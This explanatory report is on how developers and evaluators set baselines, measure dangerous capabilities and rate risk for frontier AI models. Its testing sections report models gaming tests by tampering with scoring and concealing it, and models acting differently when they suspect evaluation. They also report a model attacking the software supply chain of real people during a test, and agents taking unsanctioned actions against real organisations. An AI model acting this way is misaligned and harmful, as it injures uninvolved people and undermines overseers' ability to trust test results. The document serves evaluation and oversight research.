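*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) established a baseline without AI through a randomised experiment with 153 novices. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the control group had the internet but not these models. From June to August 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for reconstructing a virus.

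About 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group (five people), a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of the usual standard for significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

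So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. With about 76 people in each group and 7% of the control group finishing, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if more than about 20% of the AI group finish. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not rule out that the models doubled a novice's small chance of success, which might matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

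The result was also soon out of date, because METR's time horizon for the leading models had risen from 3 hours to 12 by the month Hong and colleagues published. The increase shows how far the models in the trial had fallen behind the state of the art. But the horizon measures software work, so it cannot show how much better the newer models would have been at guiding someone through a laboratory procedure.

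The control group also changes over time. Search engines now place AI-written answers above their results, and many novices have learned their biology with a chatbot. If researchers repeated the trial without accounting for this, they would be comparing strong AI with weaker AI, and a small difference would no longer show that AI adds little. They could reuse the 2025 control group as a fixed baseline, but only if the new participants, equipment and instructors closely matched the old ones.

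Trials like this take months, so developers cannot use them to clear each new model before release, but they can use them to judge how far to trust quicker tests. If a model scores well on written questions about laboratory work but does not help novices in the laboratory, developers know that the written score overstates how much the model helps, at least for that generation of models.

### Doubling the rate of progress

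Anthropic's baseline for automated research is the speed of AI progress. The company wants to know when AI has begun to accelerate its own development, because every other dangerous capability could then arrive sooner. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which it defines as "double the rate of progress".

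Anthropic explains the phrase as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which together have the effect of nine times the computing power. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double the rate would gain 81-fold in a single year.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means an 81-fold gain in a year, compared with the normal 9-fold. Progress of this kind multiplies, so the rate is the logarithm of the yearly gain, and doubling the rate squares the gain. An 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 times the normal rate (ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3). If computing power still grows threefold, automation has to make training methods 27 times as efficient to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic research has to run at three times its normal speed.

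Because the threshold is the square of the baseline, small disagreements about the baseline become large ones about the threshold. A company that observed an 81-fold change in one year would judge it as follows under three assumptions about a year without AI's help.

| Assumed yearly gain without AI | Gain needed to double the rate | Rate in an 81-fold year, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 25-fold | 2.7 times |
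| 9-fold | 81-fold | 2.0 times |
| 27-fold | 729-fold | 1.3 times |

The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic, 2026). Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling the hours of research does not necessarily double progress, since researchers may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

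### Why nobody can observe progress without AI

Version 3.4 compares the present rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The present rate must be double the higher of the two. Anthropic can calculate the historical rate from its records, but it can only guess at the expected rate because AI already does much of the research and the company has no comparison group working without it.

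The company could measure the effect of AI on a particular task by giving AI tools to some teams and withholding them from others. But the teams without AI would still use software, data and training methods that AI had helped to build, and all the teams would share the same limited supply of computers. Keeping an entire research programme free of AI for a year would give a better measure, but no company in a competitive industry is likely to do so.

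Indirect estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development vary widely, and the figures here do not measure the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Contributors at the company merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and a METR researcher argues in METR's *Notes* that this implies each researcher is more than twice as productive.

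METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure directly how fast the company was improving its models, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

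The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of posts. OpenAI's scores on the same kind of index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through problems in steps. Few people attributed that change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same one-off gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures of capability.

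If nostalgebraist is right, a fair baseline for Anthropic should already include the gain from reasoning models, and AI has not yet doubled the pace of progress. Time could help separate the explanations, because a one-off gain should leave progress faster but steady, while AI that speeds up its own development should make progress keep accelerating. But waiting for that evidence would use up much of the warning the threshold is meant to give.

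In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold in July. Outsiders cannot settle whether they had from what METR published, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions on the ground that the details could show rivals how to go faster, and concedes that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

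Anthropic's July revision clarified that AI could double the rate of progress compared with a world without it and still not cross the threshold. For example, progress might stay at ninefold a year when it would have slowed to threefold without AI because the easy ideas had run out (ln 9 / ln 3 = 2). Anthropic says it would not count this as crossing the threshold, since the same balance might continue and progress might never take off. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But half of the company's progress would then come from AI, so an assessor should ask separately how much of the research AI does and who checks it.

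### OpenAI's 2024 baseline

OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against its own research in 2024 rather than against a world without AI. A model reaches "High" if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by improvement of one model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

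OpenAI's baseline, a calendar year, is simpler to apply than a hypothetical world, but OpenAI requires a much greater acceleration than Anthropic before it reaches its most serious level. If normal progress is 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a company working at OpenAI's multiple of five times the normal rate would gain 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year, compared with 81-fold at Anthropic's multiple of two. The two companies measure progress differently, so these figures show only how far apart the multiples are.

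*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold comes too late because about three years of effective progress would build up before OpenAI had to act. The arithmetic supports this, since seven months at five times the 2024 speed would produce almost three years of 2024 progress. The appearance of a superhuman agent is supposed to give earlier warning, but OpenAI does not say how it would recognise one. The essay also argues that OpenAI has no working definition of a "generational improvement" and certifies the result itself. It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has passed two months. That would be easier to check, but it would share the weaknesses of METR's human comparison.

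### Evidence that the normal rate has moved

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that could help define a generation of models. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A lower loss means better prediction. A model with a loss of 0.99 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, it is as if it were choosing among 2.1.

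OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports model losses on company code held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A safety team that planned its work on the rate of 2022 to 2025 would have badly overestimated how long it had.

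The change does not show that AI is driving its own progress. OpenAI credits it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of ordinary human research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this explanation. If Cotra and colleagues had started their first line at GPT-4, the earlier rate would have been even lower and the ratio probably well above seven. The ratio is a poor measure of acceleration when the earlier rate is close to zero, so the recent rate is more useful.

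There are also doubts about the measurements. Thezvi mentions that OpenAI may have changed how its models split text into tokens, which can alter the loss without any change in ability, and that the small test set may have produced the shape of the curve. Neither has been shown to explain the curve.

Loss also fails to capture much of the important progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives his comparison with the benchmark index that Anthropic uses.

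| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 would have reached a limit based on loss before the more capable o3 did. The step from o1 to o3, which OpenAI's framework uses as its example of a generational improvement, barely shows in the loss. An organisation that tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress in 2024 and then a sudden acceleration in 2026. One that tracked the index would have placed the change earlier, so a company needs at least two measures to establish its normal rate of progress.

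If OpenAI is right that people and computers caused most of the 2026 acceleration, a company using Anthropic's rule could argue that the new rate belongs in the baseline as the fastest progress seen without significant help from AI. It would then wait for progress to double again from there, to about 14 times the 2022–2025 rate on the loss measure. Fixing the comparison period in advance would prevent this, but some ordinary human progress would then count as a warning sign.

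### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk one model adds to what people could already do with other tools and models. The case for using it as a baseline is practical. If anyone can download the weights of a rival's model that gives dangerous help, a company that blocks such help in its own model inconveniences legitimate users but barely slows attackers, who can use the rival's.

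OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to support that claim.

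Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve its risk reports. When an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from such systems to be high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. It also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others have released.

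The objection is that every developer can make the same argument. In the earlier example, a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of succeeding at a dangerous project. If five companies then release models in turn, each raising the chance by one percentage point, the fifth can truthfully say that it raised the risk only from 5% to 6%. The other four can each say that withdrawing their model now would achieve little, yet together the five have made success six times as likely. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems. Those risks are unavoidable only for a company acting alone, because all five could avoid them by acting together.

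OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage. The company with the weakest safeguards cannot use the clause, so two companies that both followed it honestly could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But either could lower its safeguards close to the level of a careless third company, and the clause does not oblige OpenAI to restore its safeguards if that company later improves its own. OpenAI's reviewers may also struggle to confirm what safeguards a competitor uses, since they have to rely on public evidence.

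Anthropic's rule lets more people refuse approval, but they all sit within the company's own governance, and relying on marginal risk does not by itself require an outside review. Approval would mean more if the board and the trust also saw the total risk against a fixed baseline. In the example, they would see that total risk had risen from 1% to 6%, as well as the one percentage point that Anthropic's own model had added.

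## Measuring capability when tests wear out

Once an assessor has fixed a baseline, developers and outside evaluators measure the model against it, mainly with tests. They use the scores to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold in its developer's safety framework. Tests become less useful as models improve, and in 2026 some stopped producing useful results before anyone had a good replacement.

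### The steps of an assessment

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, on how its members test for dangerous capabilities. An assessment of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon would go roughly as follows.

1. The assessors and outside specialists write a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, the steps they would take and what stops them now. They might conclude that novices can find instructions but lack the laboratory skill to follow them.
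2. They choose tasks that stand in for the difficult part, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and measure how well experts do on them.
3. They try to bring out the most the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. They remove its refusals, give it suitable tools and prompts, and allow it plenty of computing power.
4. They run the model several times on each task and score the results. They also check whether a low score reflects refusals and whether a high one reflects answers that leaked into the training data.
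5. They argue from the score to the threshold. They might say that a novice using the model would still perform far below an expert, so lack of skill remains an obstacle.

The Forum says the inference in the last step is one of the hardest parts. Using expert performance as the dividing line assumes that novices pose little danger until they come close to expert level. The Forum acknowledges this assumption and suggests safety margins where the evidence is limited.

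OpenAI acted on an uncertain inference in its treatment of GPT-6 Astra. Its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before the release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, weak tests should lead a company to use more safeguards, but this depends on the company admitting that its tests are weak.

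### Relative and bottleneck assessments

A relative assessment compares a new model with one that assessors have already examined. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) than a model the company has already judged safe to release, the company can clear it without further tests. This is quick, and it suits the smaller and cheaper models that companies release alongside their best ones. The method can't clear a model that scores well above all earlier ones, and it can miss a new kind of ability. According to the Forum's report, a model with new ways of helping in a laboratory may need a thorough assessment even if its general scores are below those of the most advanced models.

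A bottleneck assessment tests for an ability that specialists believe stands between an attacker and severe harm. If the bottleneck is laboratory skill, a company can clear a model that knows a great deal of biology but cannot guide a novice through the procedures. The result is reliable only if the specialists chose the right bottleneck. A company might find that its model cannot think up new biological threats, and overlook the help it gives with later steps. Attackers could also combine a model that is good at generating ideas with one that is good at carrying them out.

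Evaluators can depend less on such choices by simulating a long stretch of the harmful activity, with and without the model. The laboratory trial with 153 novices did this for biology. Simulations cost more and take longer, so the Forum suggests starting with a relative assessment and moving to more demanding methods only when simpler ones cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In practice, companies often use several methods at once.

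### Saturation

A test is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer measures improvement. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. Even a far more skilled successor could score no higher. The usual sign of saturation is that successive models score close together near the top of one test while harder tests still separate them.

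Saturation particularly weakens safety arguments because developers depend on low scores, which on a well-run test are evidence that a model lacks an ability. When its tests saturate, a company loses this evidence without gaining much evidence of danger, because a perfect score on a test that is easier than the real task shows only that the model can do the easier task.

Harder tests take time to build. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building its hardest simulated computer network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months in AISI's earlier data, and in under five months by February 2026.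 At that pace, models can handle tasks twice as long by the time a new test is ready. Test designers therefore need to make tests much too hard for the models available when they start.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, introduced in the previous section, is an attempt at a scale with more room at the top. METR estimates how long each software task in its collection would take a skilled person, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

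chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it could do a person's job for a day and a half.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or about 3.7 doublings. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months since GPT-5, so the interval covers about 11 months of progress at that pace. METR could be fairly confident that Opus 4.6 was ahead of the previous summer's models, but could not tell by how much.

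The upper limit is so far above the estimate because the collection has few very long tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of the longest tasks in a test, which take a person 16 hours. Its horizon is then longer than any task in the test, and the analysts have to extrapolate.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Steepness k | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 1 | 64 hours |
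| 80% | 0.6 | 161 hours |
| 90% | 1 | 144 hours |

If there were only ten such tasks, one more success would move the estimate from 64 hours to 144. The horizon then depends more on the analysts' assumptions and on luck than on the model. METR has published a research note on how its modelling assumptions affect the results. Anyone who uses a horizon to support a safety claim should ask how many tasks in the test were longer than that horizon.

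A single time horizon also treats task length as the main source of difficulty. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and reports that agents can complete tasks there that would take people weeks. Agents did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement or stealth. They do best where they can easily check their own progress, so two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

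### Under-elicitation and cheating

A test result is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers may give the model poor tools, leave its refusals in place or stop it too early. Users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so the Forum recommends adding a margin for future improvements in technique or treating each result as valid only for a limited time.

AISI found that raising the cap on agents' computing power changed how capable they appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. On AISI's hardest network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run cost about $50, which at the same price per token is roughly 22 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded no successes.

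Testers can detect under-elicitation by increasing the budget and checking whether the score rises. If it is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found the model's limit. Erratic results on similar tasks are another warning sign, since they often come from faulty tools or prompts. The Forum advises testers to separate such fixable problems from real limits on ability, and to base their level of effort on the resources a realistic attacker would have.

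Drawing out a model's full capability can make a test dangerous. AISI has tested models with their cyber filters switched off and access to the open internet, since a capable attacker would have an unfiltered model and internet access. During one such test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI ran its hardest network without internet access, which is safer but could understate what an attacker's model would achieve.

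Cheating causes errors in the opposite direction, because a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has found the answer online or tampered with the scoring. AISI reported in July that every model it had checked for this behaviour attempted it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did as well as whether it reached the goal. METR found cheating in some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, and according to The Decoder, cheating heavily compromised METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Time-horizon tests have fewer long tasks than shorter ones, so a few false successes on the long tasks can badly distort the estimate.

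### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone may be testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This matters most for claims about propensity, or how a model tends to behave, but a model could also deliberately underperform on capability tests.

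A hypothetical model might misbehave in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of cases (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). In real use, where it suspects nothing, the rate could be about seven times as high. Testers could look only at the cases where the model suspected nothing, but 500 tests would contain about 20 of these, with perhaps two instances of misbehaviour. Those 20 cases might also be unusual in other ways.

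The 96% figure does not show how much Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own measure uses tools that read a model's internal states. Reviewers scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It adds that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

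Believing that it is in a test could make a model behave better or worse. In the July incident, Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In this case, the belief that it was in a test may have made the model behave worse.

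Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test can do real damage. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or compare how a model behaves when it does and does not suspect a test, but the comparison is difficult when it almost always suspects one.

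### A sudden jump on a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers check whether a model can carry out a complete attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

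AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and press reports add the numbers of runs, the times and the costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success was not luck. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher.

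The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards on the models, no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, some Windows protections switched off, and software updates that dated from before September. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. Other conditions made the test harder, as the models had no internet access and no human help. AISI notes that better tools or a larger budget could have improved the results. These conditions matter less when comparing models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol ran under the same ones.

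The National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI counted how many each model finished. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone tracking only completed attacks would have seen no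 successes until April, but the step counts gave some warning. Zero Energy has no planted route and so no fixed list of steps, which makes it more realistic but partial progress probably harder to score.

Scores on sets of smaller tasks also rose more gradually. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security firm, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
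|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Scores at least doubled on every set except the elite one, but none went from zero to a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, so the labels may not reflect what is difficult for a model. However, scoring does not explain the whole jump. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. A company that relies on a single range could go from a reassuring result to an alarming one between two releases, so it needs graded tests as well.

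### A staff survey in place of tests

Anthropic had to make a safety argument in February 2026 after its tests for automated research had mostly saturated. Its *Risk Report* (2026) used five pieces of evidence to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to replace human researchers, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
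|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | Solved about 21 of 45 |
| Internal research tasks, first set | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Internal research tasks, second set | Scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None" believed that the model met the threshold |
| Speed of model improvement | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

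Anthropic could no longer use the second set of internal tasks to support its claim, because Opus 4.6 had passed the limit, which the test's designer had set by judgement. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, which asked staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months and with better tools. Staff said the model had a great deal of raw ability but could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself. Their median estimate of the productivity gain from using it was 100%.

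METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that Anthropic had miscounted one of 16 staff answers on whether the model was likely to meet the threshold. Five staff had initially given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more accurate count was that, after follow-up, 15 people thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold and one had not directly answered.

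One answer makes little difference to the total, but the follow-up makes more. Before the follow-up, nearly a third of the staff had not chosen "unlikely". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so any pressure could only have moved the result towards lower risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked this box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any figure.

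METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title and introduction told staff that it was meant to help rule a higher safety level in or out, and one table referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's own trials of AI coding tools had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. The sample of 16 was also small.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument that a model unable to replace the company's researchers could not dangerously accelerate research. METR replied that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing everyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

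METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of the model, early MirrorCode results, and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

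METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to use the original. Anthropic made no redactions, although the agreement allowed it to block publication.

METR's reasoning is sound for a model that has been in public use for months, but a company has no record of public use when it decides whether to release a new model, and may never have one for a model it uses only internally. METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, by which time Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover. To support the same conclusion before a release, Anthropic would have needed better evidence of its own. METR suggested tracking the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods and its research spending, which might reveal an acceleration earlier than a survey could.

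METR took a broader approach in its own study of models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published the same month. It combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, such as trying to hack METR's infrastructure, and information from the companies about how their staff used AI agents. It also looked for things that had not happened but probably would have if the models were more capable. Open-ended challenges are harder to saturate because a model can always do them better, and information about real use does not depend on a test. But eight challenges are too few for a meaningful error bar, so the conclusions depend heavily on the judgement of the people who interpret the results.

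## Turning uncertain evidence into a risk rating

A test score measures what a model can do. To estimate the risk from it, an assessor has to work out how the ability could lead to harm, how often that might happen and how bad it would be. The assessor then compares the result with the organisation's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. The evidence on AI is thin at every stage, so the rating should show how uncertain it is.

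### From an ability to a chain of events

Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which start with an accident and work back to its possible causes, and event trees, which start with a failure and follow what could happen next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to adapt such methods to AI, though the field is still young. In its simplified example, a moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages, then demands ransoms from small firms. AI reduces the skill and time needed at each step, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often.

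Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, helped develop a way to put numbers on such chains. Ziosi and colleagues report that it has already been used to build nine models of cybersecurity risk.

1. The analysts choose a few scenarios that represent the wider hazard.
2. They break each scenario into a sequence of events and attach a quantity to each, such as the chance that a deceptive email works.
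3. They estimate these quantities for attackers who have no help from AI, which gives a baseline.
4. They use benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how far AI changes each quantity.
5. They combine the estimates statistically into an overall figure for the risk.

The table applies these steps to the ransom example, with invented numbers.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
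| Firms attacked in a year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the email works | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that the attackers then take over the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the firm then suffers the full loss | 50% | 60% |
| Successful attacks in a year | 5 | 36 |
| Total loss at $200,000 per attack | $1 million | $7.2 million |

No single quantity more than doubles, but the total loss is 7.2 times as large because the changes multiply. A company that looked at each step separately could conclude that AI made little difference.

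Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the four estimates in the "With AI" column could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 16 times too high to 16 times too low, a 256-fold range, but reaching either extreme would require all four errors to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the results fall within a 14-fold range. If experts all overrate the same benchmark, however, their errors will be related and the true range will be wider than that.

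The fourth step is the weakest for AI, because it relies on benchmark scores to indicate how well real attacks would go. Ziosi and colleagues note that real tasks with vague goals and hard-to-measure outcomes are difficult to reproduce in tests. Some severe events, such as a loss of control over an AI system, have never happened, so there may be no past cases to check the model against. Analysts then have to ask experts for estimates, and Ziosi and colleagues think the limits of this practice for AI are underexplored. Asking each expert separately for a range, with reasons, at least shows where they disagree.

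### A 5,000-fold range

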